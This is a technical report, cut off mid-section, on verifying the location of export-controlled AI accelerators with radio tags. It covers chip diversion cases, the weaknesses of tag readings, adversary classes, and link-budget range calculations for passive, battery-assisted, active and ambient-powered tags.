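# Verifying where AI chips are with radio tags: power source, range, lifetime and tamper resistance

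## What has to be verified and what a tag reading can prove

An AI accelerator is a processor built for AI workloads, most often a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) delivered on a board inside a server. The United States and some other governments control where companies may send the most advanced accelerators, and want to check that they stay at their authorised location. One option is to attach a radio tag, a small device that sends an identifier by radio to a reader, to the chip, server or crate. Warehouses have long used such tags to count stock. Nobody appears to have published a field trial of tags on AI accelerators, though, so most of the evidence on how tags perform comes from logistics, nuclear safeguards and arms control, where the goods, and often the people trying to defeat the tags, are different.

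### Export controls and diversion

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the rules. This is difficult because American firms design most of these chips but factories abroad make them, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), regards each of those sales as an opening for smugglers. Diversion is the usual term for moving controlled chips to a place or user without authorisation. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The somewhat more than ten schemes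 that prosecutors and journalists have exposed provide a minimum, and the rest of the estimate comes from statistical modelling.

Many of the known routes run through third countries. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that works from trade and corporate records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes a still unproven American indictment from October 2026, which alleges that a computer supplier bought servers with false end-user documents. According to the indictment, one consignment of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer based in China. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said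 servers that had reportedly turned up in Shanghai were units it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia.

The US government has responded by widening its export controls. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licences, with exceptions, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further and make chipmakers track where their chips are, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. More licences mean more promises about location, and someone has to check them. In this report, the verifier is whoever does the checking, whether an export-control agency or an auditor, and the holder is the company or state that physically has the chips.

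Checking where a chip is poses different problems in transit, in storage and in use. In transit, chips sit unpowered in crates and pass from one carrier to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers at this stage, at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026, falsely declared as ordinary electronic goods. In storage, chips are still unpowered but stay in one place, perhaps for months, in a warehouse that the verifier may never have seen. In use, they run in data centre racks, which technicians occasionally open to replace failed boards.

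A chip can provide evidence of its own location only once it is running in a data centre. The leading technical proposal, delay-based location verification, estimates where a chip is from how long it takes to respond to servers at known locations. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that this leaves the whole period between export and installation uncovered, because a chip in a box cannot respond. A tag can work on a box, which is the main reason to take tags seriously for verifying chip location.

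### How a tag system works

In every tag system, someone fixes a tag to an accelerator or server and enters it in a registry, which links the tag's identifier to that item and its authorised location. Later, a reader either sends a query or listens, and the tag sends its identifier. The reader stores the identifier with the time and its own position. The verifier then looks up the identifier in the registry and compares the reader's position with the authorised location.

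The tags themselves come in five classes:

- A passive tag has no battery and draws its power from the reader's radio field.
- A battery-assisted passive tag, also called semi-passive, runs its circuits from a battery but answers by reflecting the reader's signal.
- An active tag uses its own battery to transmit its own signal.
- An ambient-powered tag has no battery and harvests energy from surrounding radio signals, light or heat.
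- A shipment tracker is an active device that works out its own position, usually from satellites or phone masts, and reports it over a mobile or satellite network.

The registry gets less attention than the radio, but the radio is useless without it. A diversion case reported by Bloomberg illustrates what a good record can do. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*, a Singapore company bought 22 servers from Dell, the hardware reportedly ended up with a firm in Shanghai, and the reporters confirmed the servers' serial numbers with a source familiar with Dell's sale. In effect, the reporters did a registry lookup by hand.

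BIS has no such registry for current locations. It holds the quantities and end users named in licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these figures total past shipments and do not show what is at a site today. The ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. One group of approved data-centre operators had to keep logs and report twice a year under the Data Center Validated End User authorisation. The November 2026 rule removes that authorisation, according to Holland & Knight. A tag scheme's operator would therefore have to build the registry first. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry for their own purposes, and concede that covering re-exports from third countries would need cooperation that some governments may not give.

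In a single paragraph of *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Brass and Aarne reject tags altogether. They argue that short-range radio works over distances from about a centimetre to about 100 metres, so someone would have to install readers in every data centre beforehand, and that this would not be worthwhile without universal agreement and better ways of authenticating the equipment. This seems right for a regulator who wants to check chips from another continent. The objection is weaker where the verifier, or someone the verifier trusts, is already on site, such as at a port, in a bonded warehouse or during an inspection. The short range is even useful there, because a tag that a reader can detect is normally close to it.

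### What has to be true for "this accelerator is here"

Suppose a tag reader in a Singapore data centre logs tag 4471 at noon, and the registry pairs that tag with a particular accelerator. This reading shows that the accelerator was in Singapore at noon only if five separate claims are true, and the radio exchange alone establishes none of them beyond doubt.

**The verifier must confirm where the reader is.** Except for shipment trackers, tags cannot determine their own location, so the log records the reader's location instead. If the holder's own staff carry a handheld reader, they can take it to wherever the hardware has gone and enter the authorised address. Adding a satellite receiver to the reader gives limited protection, because GPS signals can be faked and reception is poor inside a building full of metal. IAPS cites one demonstration in which researchers faked GPS signals with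 a device built for about $200, and another in which a team steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. The simplest remedy is for the verifier's own inspector to hold the reader, or for the verifier to bolt it to a wall and seal it. Shipment trackers are also vulnerable because they get their position from satellite signals, so anyone who fakes those signals around the crate can falsify the reported location.

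**The tag was near the reader at that time.** Receiving a tag's radio message does not prove that the tag is nearby. In a relay attack, one device beside the reader and another beside the tag, hundreds of kilometres away, pass messages back and forth so that the tag seems to be in the room. Simpler attacks are to replay an answer recorded the day before or to edit the time in the log. With ordinary readers, the only evidence of closeness is that a signal arrived, which is reasonable evidence in a warehouse with honest staff but weak evidence anywhere else.

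**The tag is genuine.** A simple tag broadcasts a fixed number, and anyone who has read the number can write it to a blank tag. The verifier can't tell the copy from the original by the number alone. Tags that can prove they hold a secret key are much harder to copy, as long as the key stays secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies key extraction as the main security problem for chips that attest to their own location, because anyone who extracts the private key can fake the location. A tag with a key has the same problem, and its holder has physical access to it for years.

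**The tag is still on the item it was issued for.** This claim is the easiest to defeat. Someone can peel the tag off, leave it in the authorised hall and ship the server. Later readings will still show a genuine tag close to a reader in the right place, and no server will appear missing from the log. Preventing this depends on the binding, the mechanical attachment that destroys the tag or leaves a trace if the tag is moved. Cryptography in the radio exchange can't make up for a weak binding.

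**The item is the registered accelerator.** A tag reading alone does not prove this. The tag may still be attached to its server after the accelerator boards inside have been removed. The server may be a dummy, as prosecutors allege in a 2026 case about replica servers that Avellar and Grunewald describe. The registry entry may also have been wrong from the start, through error or deceit. A tag on a crate is evidence only about the crate, so to confirm that the accelerators are inside, a verifier also needs a seal on the crate and a trustworthy account of who packed it.

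A verifier can confirm that an object is the registered chip only by taking it out of its crate and examining it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a quick screen, then powering up some of the chips to check their identities with cryptographic keys. An adversary with physical access might extract those keys, so Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising a GPU by the peculiarities of its hardware instead. They report up to 100% correct re-identification, but only in small-scale tests, so it is unclear how well the method would work across tens of thousands of near-identical parts.

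If a chip's holder wants to cheat, a verifier can be only as confident in the whole chain as in the claim that is easiest to falsify, because the holder will attack that one. Estimating an error rate for each claim and combining them would be reasonable only if accidents were the sole threat. Spending more on a tag's cryptography is therefore wasted as long as someone can remove the tag in ten minutes with a heat gun.

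### Four things a verifier may want to know

People who argue about whether tags "work" are often asking different questions. IAPS lists several ways a regulator might use location data, from confirming that a chip is at its registered site to spotting large unreported clusters. For tags, four goals are worth distinguishing.

The most modest thing to verify is **presence at one moment**, meaning that the accelerator was there when someone checked. A good tag reading is decent evidence of this if the verifier has dealt with the five claims above. Precision is rarely a problem, because a reading that can be trusted places the item within metres of the reader. Delay-based methods can be off by anything from ten to a thousand kilometres, which matters in places like Gdansk in Poland, only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

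**Continuous presence** requires more evidence, because an item can move between readings. If two readings at the same spot are a time *t* apart and the item can travel at speed *v*, it could have gone as far as *vt*/2 away and come back. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are about 300 km apart, and a lorry averaging 75 km/h makes the round trip in eight hours, so one reading a day in Singapore does not rule out a trip to Kuala Lumpur between readings. But an accelerator that someone has to unplug, drive across a border, install and bring back before the next day's reading will not do much computing, so for accelerators a gap of a day is probably tolerable where a gap of three months is not. Avellar and Grunewald use similar reasoning for a different check, in which the verifier names random chips and the holder must send them to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline is short so that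 chips that have left the country cannot easily get back in time.

The item can also be monitored between readings. Scher and Thiergart's general approach is to locate the chips once, by inspection or at the factory, and then monitor them, for example with security cameras in the data centre. A tamper-evident seal can similarly show whether anyone has opened it since the last reading.

**Absence from a forbidden place** is the main concern of export controls. A regulator may not care whether a server is in Penang or Johor so long as it is not in Shenzhen. The only good way to show this with tags is to find the server somewhere else, since a reliable reading in Malaysia is also evidence that it is not in China at that moment. A lack of readings in China is poor evidence, because the verifier is unlikely to have readers there and a smuggler would have thrown the tags away anyway.

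A tag can go unread even when its chip is present. Suppose a registry lists 1,000 accelerators in a hall, ten of them are gone, and the reader detects 98% of the tags present (its read rate). One pass would miss about 20 of the 990 tags present, so the verifier would have about 30 missing readings, only ten of them from accelerators that are gone. If the misses were random, a second pass would detect nearly all of the 20. In practice, misses often aren't random. A tag behind a steel panel or with a dead battery will fail on every pass, so repeated scans can't distinguish it from a tag that is gone.

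A missing tag reading does not prove that a chip has been diverted, because chips are also removed for legitimate replacement and tags can fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 controlled GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. IAPS observes that an adversary can block location reporting as well as fake it. A tag reader cannot distinguish a tag wrapped in foil from one that has failed, so a cheat could block a tag and claim that it broke. A missing reading can still justify an inspection, and a scheme needs a rule, agreed beforehand, on how many gaps the holder may leave unexplained, and for how long, before an inspector visits.

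The last goal is **a complete inventory with nothing undeclared**, which tags alone cannot achieve. A reader detects only tags, so it gives no sign of hardware that never had one or lost it on the way. That includes accelerators sold before the scheme began, such as whatever part of those 450,000 chips is still running, and any diverted before the tagging point.

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald write contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's clandestine weapons programme. The agency later began judging states on a much broader range of information. A similar difficulty arises with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation over possible diversion. It has hired an American law firm to take a full inventory of its GPUs, according to Tom's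 Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, but has not disclosed how many it owns. If the law firm tagged every GPU it found, outsiders would have a good record of those GPUs but would not know whether Megaspeed had others.

An independent count of the chips produced can bring a verifier closer to accounting for all of them. The supply chain for these chips is narrow, and Scher and Thiergart think that following chips out of it is more promising than searching the world for secret data centres. If every new accelerator got its tag and registry entry at the factory, and the factory's output figures were reliable, the verifier could subtract the chips it had accounted for from the total produced. This would give the number of missing chips but not their locations.

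### Three classes of adversary

Whether any of these weaknesses matters depends on who holds the chips. Writing for IAPS, Brass and Aarne sort chip holders into three classes taken from earlier work by Aarne, Fist and Withers, which are also useful for judging tags.

*Minimally adversarial* holders, such as an American technology company under domestic regulation, spend little on cheating and strongly want to avoid being caught. Basic security is enough for them because the penalty is the main deterrent. A cheap tag with a number that can be copied, read by the company's own staff, might work well enough as a bookkeeping aid.

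*Covertly adversarial* holders will spend a lot of money to defeat a mechanism but still want to stay hidden. Brass and Aarne have in mind international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to an adversarial government, and they think such holders call for exceptionally secure hardware or software. To stay hidden, these holders have to keep the readings coming by cloning tags, relaying their signals or moving them to dummies. Most of the engineering in a serious tag scheme is meant to stop them.

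*Openly adversarial* holders are rogue states and their intelligence agencies. They have large resources and do not mind being discovered, so protection against them has to be provably secure. Tags offer little here because a government that has decided to keep the chips can turn inspectors away and remove the tags openly. At most, the verifier learns promptly that this has happened.

The three classes combine how much a cheat can spend with how much he fears exposure, and some smugglers fit none of them well. A trading company set up for one transaction has limited resources and, once the servers have gone, no reputation to lose. It doesn't need to clone the tags. It can cut them off, and will have closed by the time anyone notices. Better tags would help only by raising the alarm sooner. A tracker that the trader doesn't know about may help. *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes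 Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025) quotes a Reuters report in which two people said that American authorities had secretly put trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to be diverted to China. This can work for a few suspect shipments, but it would be hard to extend to every shipment because smugglers would then expect trackers and look for them.

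## How power source and frequency set a tag's range

A tag's range depends mostly on its power source and frequency. Range makes no difference if the holder cuts the tags off, but while they stay on, it determines how many readers the verifier has to install and how precisely a reading locates the hardware.

A tag needs energy to run its chip and to answer the reader. In a battery-assisted passive tag, the battery powers only the chip. The tag answers by backscatter, which means it reflects the reader's signal and varies the reflection. Frequency affects range because it determines whether the reader and tag interact through a magnetic field, which fades within about a metre, or through radio waves, which travel farther.

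Published standards specify the frequency and signalling so that one company's readers work with another's tags. A scheme for tagging accelerators would probably use one or more of these standards. The ranges given are typical of a well-placed tag.

| Standard | Frequency | Source of power | How the tag answers | Usual range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 14443 | 13.56 MHz | Reader's magnetic field | Varies its load on the field | Up to about 10 cm |
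| ISO/IEC 15693 | 13.56 MHz | Reader's magnetic field | Varies its load on the field | Up to about 1 m |
| ISO/IEC 18000-63 | 860–960 MHz | Reader's radio waves, sometimes plus a battery | Backscatter | Metres to tens of metres |
| ISO/IEC 18000-7 | 433 MHz | Battery | Own transmitter | Up to about 100 m |
| Bluetooth Low Energy | 2.4 GHz | Battery | Own transmitter | Tens of metres indoors |
| 3GPP ambient IoT | Mobile operators' licensed bands | Harvested energy | Backscatter, or own transmitter in planned types | Indoor targets of 10–50 m |

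### Magnetic coupling: centimetres to about a metre

At low frequency (roughly 120 to 150 kHz) and high frequency (13.56 MHz), a reader and a passive tag work like the two windings of a transformer. The reader drives an alternating current through a coil, and the resulting magnetic field induces a voltage in a smaller coil in the tag. That voltage powers the chip. The chip sends data back by switching an electrical load across its coil on and off, which slightly changes the current in the reader's coil. The reader decodes these changes.

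These frequencies work through magnetism because an antenna that is small compared with the wavelength transfers energy through a magnetic field, while a large one can radiate waves (Smith, 2022, *RFID Systems*, lecture slides from KTH in Stockholm). At 13.56 MHz the wavelength is 22 m, so any coil that fits on a server is small by comparison.

The magnetic field weakens quickly with distance. On the axis of a round coil of radius *a*, the field at distance *x* is (*a*² / (*a*² + *x*²))^1.5 of its strength at the centre, so it falls roughly with the cube of distance once *x* exceeds the coil's width. ISO/IEC 15693 tags work in fields between 0.15 and 5 amperes per metre (A/m). If a coil half a metre across produces 5 A/m at its centre, the field drops to 0.15 A/m at about 0.76 m. Doubling that distance with the same coil would take about seven times the field and fifty times the power. ISO/IEC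 14443, the standard for contactless bank cards and passports, sets a minimum of 1.5 A/m and a maximum of 7.5 A/m. By the same calculation, a coil 10 cm across that produces the maximum field at its centre has a range of about 7 cm.

Covering a data hall with magnetic readers is therefore impractical. But an inspector who holds a phone or a small reader against a tag on a circuit board knows which board the identifier came from, provided the tag is genuine. Metal still interferes with these tags, because the magnetic field drives currents in a nearby metal sheet that oppose the field. Tags meant for metal surfaces therefore need a layer of magnetic material or a spacer behind the coil.

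Magnetic systems can also use battery-powered tags. One example is RuBee (IEEE standard 1902.1), which operates at 131 kHz and was designed for harsh environments and high-security storage. It is a niche product compared with the UHF tags that warehouses buy by the billion.

### How far a reader can power a UHF tag

At ultra-high frequency (UHF), between 860 and 960 MHz, the wavelength is about a third of a metre, short enough for a sticker-sized antenna to radiate well. The main standard is ISO/IEC 18000-63, also known as RAIN or EPC Gen2. The reader transmits a steady wave, and the tag's chip turns part of it into direct current. Once it has enough power, the chip decodes the reader's command and replies by switching its antenna between a state that absorbs the wave and one that reflects it.

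For a passive tag, the hard part has usually been getting enough power to the chip. The Friis equation describes how much power one antenna receives from another in empty space:

*P* = *E* × *G* × (*λ* / 4π*d*)²

Here *P* is the power that reaches the chip and *E* is the reader's radiated power, including the focusing effect of its antenna. *G* is the gain of the tag's antenna, *λ* the wavelength and *d* the distance. If *P* is the least power on which the chip can run, the greatest distance is:

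*d* = (*λ* / 4π) × √(*E* × *G* / *P*)

Engineers do this calculation in decibels, which turn multiplication into addition. Ten decibels (dB) is a factor of ten in power, and 3 dB is about a factor of two. Power in dBm is relative to one milliwatt, and antenna gain in dBi is relative to an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions.

A worked example needs some assumptions:

- The reader radiates 36 dBm, or 4 W. This is what American rules for unlicensed transmitters allow, according to Chakraborty, Roy and Jandhyala, in *Revisiting RFID Link Budgets for Technology Scaling*, who assume 1 W fed into an antenna with 6 dBi of gain.
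- The frequency is 915 MHz, so the wavelength is 0.328 m.
- The tag has a simple dipole antenna with a gain of 2 dBi.
- The chip needs −24 dBm, about 4 millionths of a watt. NXP's *UCODE Nxm RAIN RFID IC with Configurable Memory* gives this figure for a current chip.

The signal can then lose 36 + 2 + 24 = 62 dB on the way and still run the chip. That is a factor of about 1.6 million in power. The range is the square root of that factor, about 1,260, multiplied by *λ*/4π, which is 2.6 cm, or about 33 m in total.

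That is a best case, because many readers send a circularly polarised wave to detect tags at any angle, and a straight dipole picks up only half of its power. This 3 dB loss cuts the range to about 23 m. Range is proportional to the square root of power, so every 6 dB of loss halves it and every 20 dB divides it by ten. If metal near the tag causes a further 20 dB of loss, the range falls to about 2.3 m.

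The 2.3 m range on metal may be too low, because it assumes 20 dB of loss in each direction. In *RF tag antenna performance on various materials using radio link budgets*, Griffin, Durgin and colleagues (2006) measured 915 MHz antennas attached to cardboard, plywood, acrylic, water, antifreeze, minced beef and a slab of aluminium. They found that attachment to a material can add more than 20 dB of loss to the backscatter link over the round trip. Split evenly, that is a little over 10 dB each way, which would give the example tag a range of about 7 m. A badly placed label on a steel chassis could plausibly lose 20 dB each way, but a tag designed for metal should do much better.

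Chip sensitivity changes more from year to year than the other inputs. In its datasheet, Impinj (2025), an American maker of tag chips, gives a sensitivity of −25.5 dBm for its M800 series and claims up to 2 dB more when the reader shapes its start-up signal suitably. Impinj quotes the −25.5 dBm figure "with a dipole antenna" of 2.15 dBi, so it appears to include the antenna's gain already. Adding another 2 dBi would count the gain twice and raise the M800's calculated range from about 31 m to 39 m. If NXP's −24 dBm also includes an antenna, the 33 m in the example should be 26 m.

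Tag chips now need much less power to switch on, which has increased their range. *Long-range miniature ceramic RFID tags* (2020) calculated that, in its set-up, an older Impinj chip needing −17 dBm would switch on at 5.3 m from the reader, and a newer one needing −22 dBm at 9 m. Going from −17 to −25.5 dBm cuts the power a chip needs by a factor of seven, but multiplies the range by only 2.7, because range increases with the square root of the reduction in power.

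The Friis equation also assumes that the antenna passes all the power it collects to the chip. Nikitin and two colleagues at Impinj (2026) multiply the result by a matching coefficient, which is below one whenever the antenna and chip are electrically mismatched. A surface that shifts the antenna's tuning can cause a mismatch. Indoors, reflections from walls and racks also cancel the wave at some spots and strengthen it at others. *A Survey on Radio Frequency Identification as a Scalable Technology* (2021) gives the range of off-the-shelf UHF tags as somewhat more than 15 m. But a draft study by 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, gives the usual reading range as a few metres, so users either walk around with handheld scanners or pay for gates that goods pass through.

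### The way back, and what a battery adds

Powering the chip is only half of the exchange, because the reflected answer has to reach the reader with enough strength for it to decode. The signal now spreads out twice, so its power falls with the fourth power of distance:

*R* = *E* × *G*² × *A* × *M* × (*λ* / 4π*d*)⁴

*R* is the power that returns to the reader, *A* the gain of the reader's antenna and *M* the share of the power that remains after the tag modulates it. If the reader's antenna has a gain of 6 dBi and modulation removes 6 dB (three quarters of the power), the terms other than path loss add up to 36 + 2 + 2 + 6 − 6 = 40 dBm. If the reader can decode signals down to −90 dBm, a trillionth of a watt, the signal can lose 130 dB over the round trip, or 65 dB each way, which corresponds to about 46 m.

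Other sources roughly support the 6 dB loss for modulation. *Theoretical Limits of Backscatter Communications* (2023) assumes an efficiency of 25%, which is a 6 dB loss. Nikitin's equations give a loss of about 5 dB for the reflection change that Impinj lists for the M800, or about 8 dB counting only the parts of the signal that carry data. With those losses, the limit would be 49 m or 41 m, respectively.

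Receiver sensitivity matters more. A reader has to pick up the tag's faint reflection while its own transmitter is running. In Chakraborty and colleagues' example, a reader transmitting 1 W leaks about 30 milliwatts into its own receiver. After the receiver's processing, the noise on that leakage is about −91 dBm for the fastest tag signals and about −103 dBm for slow ones, so readers reach further if the tag answers slowly. *Theoretical Bounds for Optimized Doppler-Based Motion Detection in UHF-RFID Readers* (2025) gives a sensitivity of −95.8 dBm for the Impinj R700 reader in its most sensitive mode. The ceramic-tag researchers used a cheap reader that could not decode signals weaker than −50 dBm.

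With the other assumptions unchanged, the reader alone makes this much difference:

| Weakest signal the reader can decode | Range of the return link | What limits a −24 dBm passive tag |
|---|---|---|
| −50 dBm (cheap reader) | 4.6 m | The reader |
| −80 dBm (better older reader) | 26 m | The reader |
| −90 dBm (worked example) | 46 m | Power to the chip, at 33 m |
| −95.8 dBm (Impinj R700, slow mode) | 65 m | Power to the chip, at 33 m |

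Chakraborty and colleagues predicted this crossover. They argued that as chips came to need less power, the return link would limit passive tags as well as battery-assisted ones, and with a −80 dBm reader it now does. The traditional view was that passive tags were limited by the power reaching the chip.

With a battery, the tag no longer has to draw power from the reader's signal, but its reply is no easier for the reader to detect. In the worked example, a battery extends the range from 33 m to 46 m, or about 40%. Polarisation and metal don't change that ratio if they weaken the signal equally in both directions, so the tag that reached 2.3 m beside metal would reach 3.3 m with a battery. The gain was larger with older chips, which needed more power. A chip needing −17 dBm would reach only about 15 m in the same set-up, so a battery would have tripled its range. Battery-assisted tags' reputation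 for long range partly dates from such chips.

*Theoretical Limits of Backscatter Communications* gives a longer range for battery-assisted tags, up to 100 m. At that distance, the signal in the worked example would return at −103 dBm, 13 dB too weak for the assumed reader and 7 dB too weak for the R700's best mode. Reaching 100 m would require a clear line of sight, plus higher-gain antennas, a better receiver or some amplification in the tag.

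For checking on accelerators, the better reasons to want a battery are signal margin and sensing. At 33 m, where the passive chip is about to switch off, the returning signal is still 6 dB stronger than the reader needs. Tags also need more power to do more than report a number. Writing to the memory of Impinj's M800 takes −20 dBm, compared with −25.5 dBm for reading, which nearly halves the distance at which it works. A battery can supply the extra power. Most usefully, a battery-assisted tag can record temperature, shock or the opening of a lid between readings, when a passive tag has no power, and report it at the next reading. However, someone has to replace the battery or the tag after some years.

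### Active tags: tens of metres to kilometres

With active tags, the reader only has to receive a signal. Tags that follow ISO/IEC 18000-7 transmit at 433 MHz, and armed forces have used them on shipping containers. Bluetooth tags transmit at 2.4 GHz, and ordinary phones can receive their signals.

Suppose an active 433 MHz tag transmits 0 dBm (one milliwatt), the receiver can decode −100 dBm, and neither antenna has any gain. The signal can then lose 100 dB, a loss it reaches after about 5.5 km in free space. The UHF reader in the earlier example radiates 4,000 times as much power but reaches only 33 m, because a passive chip must collect about 4 microwatts from the signal to run at all. The active tag's receiver has its own power supply and can decode a signal 40 million times weaker.

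With the same power and receiver, a Bluetooth tag would reach only about 1 km, because an antenna of a given gain is smaller at Bluetooth's shorter wavelength and catches less of the passing wave. The waves themselves do not weaken faster in empty space at higher frequencies.

The 5.5 km range assumes free space. For cluttered interiors, a common assumption is that beyond the first metre, signal power falls with the fourth power of distance instead of the square. That reduces the range to about 74 m, which is in line with the practical figure of up to about 100 m for 433 MHz tags. If power falls with the cube of distance, the range is about 310 m. A verifier would therefore have to measure the range in the actual building, and it could change when someone moves a row of racks.

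Among tags that transmit actively, shipment trackers can be tracked from the greatest distance, because their signal only has to reach the nearest phone mast or a satellite. The verifier then relies on the position the tracker reports, not on the tracker's distance from a receiver.

### Ambient-powered tags

An ambient-powered tag harvests energy over time and stores it in a capacitor. The energy can come from radio waves, light, heat or motion, according to *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025), an overview of recent 3GPP work. 3GPP is standardising such tags as "ambient IoT" (internet of things), and it chose indoor inventory as one of the first uses, which is close to what a verifier would want in a data hall.

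The simplest 3GPP device draws about one microwatt at its peak and replies by backscatter, much like a passive UHF tag. The more capable ones draw a few hundred microwatts. *Low-Complex Waveform, Modulation and Coding Designs for 3GPP Ambient IoT* (2025) divides these into device 2a, which amplifies the signal it reflects, and device 2b, which generates its own. *Fast Inventory for 3GPP Ambient IoT Considering Device Unavailability* (Wu, Takeda and colleagues, 2025) reports maximum distance targets of 10 to 15 m for the simplest device and 15 to 50 m for the others. 3GPP derived these design targets from link budgets, and deployed tags may fall short of them.

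A tag that stores energy can work where a reader could not run it continuously, but it has to charge before it can answer. Wu and colleagues, at the chip company Qualcomm, describe an example tag that receives −36 dBm, about one sixteenth of what the NXP chip needs, and converts 5% of it into stored energy. The tag takes nearly 20 seconds to collect the 250 billionths of a joule it needs to wake up, so an inspector walking past at normal speed would miss it. In simulations, the team cut the time for a full inventory of hundreds of tags by 50% to 83%, partly by having tags sleep between the reader's calls. These changes do not speed up the initial charging, which depends on how much energy arrives.

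A tag can draw its power from light instead of from the reader. *Long range battery-less PV-powered RFID tag sensors* (2019) describes a UHF tag with a small solar cell that makes it about 10 dB more sensitive than a passive tag, which would triple the distance at which it can pick up the reader's signal. The tag still replies by backscatter, though, and the paper notes that because readers can only detect signals down to about −80 dBm, the return link soon becomes the limit on range.

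The longer-range types are not yet available to buy. 3GPP's Release 19 specifies how the backscattering devices communicate, and Release 20 extends the work to active types for outdoor use. *System-Level Evaluation of Uplink Access Schemes for Ambient IoT* (Agbeve, Duarte Moura and colleagues, 2026) notes that the current Release 20 work item does not specify the radio signalling of these active types, so the paper simulates them using an existing mobile technology. The simulated cell has a radius of 1.25 km, but the model assumes free-space losses and solar power, so the radius does not indicate a tag's range indoors. A more useful detail is that a simulated device stops transmitting when its capacitor runs low and stays silent until it has recharged.

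Ambient-powered tags go silent when they can't harvest enough energy, which is a problem for verifying the location of stored chips. A crate of unpowered accelerators may sit for months in a bonded warehouse with little light, heat or motion. A running server gives off plenty of heat, but by then the chip itself can respond to location checks. Ambient-powered tags also make a missing reading harder to interpret, because the tag may only have lacked power. ABI Research, a market-research firm, reports in *3GPP and Ambient IoT* that the IEEE and the Bluetooth industry group are looking at the same kind of device, so tags that work with ordinary Bluetooth receivers may also appear.

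### Why a longer range weakens the location claim

If a reader can only detect tags within 1 m, any tag it detects is in the nearest rack or the one next to it, whereas at a range of 100 m the tag may be in the next building. On a flat floor, the area where the tag could be grows with the square of the range, from about 3 square metres at 1 m to about 700 at 15 m and more than 31,000 at 100 m.

Locating a chip to within 100 m may be precise enough for export control. IAPS argues that for some purposes it may be enough to know which country a chip is in, and 100 m is enough to tell that almost everywhere. It is also comparable to the precision of the methods that shipment trackers use, which IAPS puts at roughly 3 to 100 m for GPS and 50 to 500 m for phone masts in cities. A tag's range could leave the country uncertain only near a border. For example, the strait between Singapore and the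 Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is about a kilometre wide, and a 433 MHz tag with a clear view could be read from several times that distance.

The stronger objection to long range is that it makes it easier for a holder to ship the servers and leave the tags behind. A long-range reader on the ceiling will keep logging 200 tags even if they have all been moved into one cupboard. With a range of 1 m, a person or a reader has to be at each rack, and an inspector will notice if a tag has no server behind it. Binding the tags securely to the servers would address the same problem, but short range makes weak binding easier to detect.

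Shorter range costs more, however, because it requires more readers. Covering a hall of 5,000 square metres takes at least eight readers if each reaches 15 m in all directions, and nearly 180 if each reaches 3 m. Metal racks would increase both numbers. Having someone carry a single reader along the aisles is cheaper, but this works only for inspections, not for continuous monitoring.

A verifier can change a passive tag's range when reading it by adjusting the reader's power. Reducing the power by 20 dB cuts the range in the worked example from 33 m to 3.3 m, so an inspector could sweep the hall at full power to see which tags respond, then go along the racks at low power to locate them. Impinj's M800 chip has a setting with much the same effect, which makes the chip about 20 dB less sensitive. Reducing the reader's transmit power does not shorten an active tag's range, because the tag does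 not depend on the reader for power. The verifier would have to make the receiver less sensitive instead.

Estimating distance from signal strength doesn't reduce a tag's range, but the estimates are poor because obstructions also weaken the signal. In the example, a tag at 10 m returns a signal 40 dB weaker than a tag at 1 m. If metal weakens the signal by 20 dB over the round trip, a tag about 3 m away returns a signal as strong as that of an unobstructed tag at 10 m.

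These distances assume that nobody has modified the equipment. A holder who replaced the example tag's dipole with a 14 dBi directional antenna would add 12 dB in each direction and quadruple both ranges. Even the cautious low-power reading would then reach a tag 13 m away. An amplifier hidden near the tag could extend the ranges further. A reader has to time the exchange, as ultra-wideband radios do, to set a limit that a better antenna won't extend, because no signal travels faster than light.

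## Battery life, reporting interval and trackers for shipments

A tag's battery life depends mainly on what the tag does. A small battery can last for years in a tag that sends only an identifier. A shipment tracker also has to find its position and report it over a phone network, which takes tens of thousands of times as much charge per message. Frequent reports can therefore drain its battery within weeks.

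### How long a tag's battery lasts

An active tag spends nearly all its time asleep, with little more than a clock running. At a set interval it wakes, transmits for a few thousandths of a second and goes back to sleep. Meanwhile the battery slowly loses charge through chemical reactions inside the cell, which is called self-discharge. Its lifetime is:

*L* = *C* / (*S* + *Q*/*T* + *D*)

*L* is the battery life in hours, and *C* is the battery's capacity in microamp-hours. *S* is the current the tag draws when asleep, in microamps. *Q* is the charge it uses per message, in microcoulombs, and *T* is the number of seconds between messages. *D* is the battery's self-discharge, expressed as an average current. The units match because one microcoulomb per second is one microamp.

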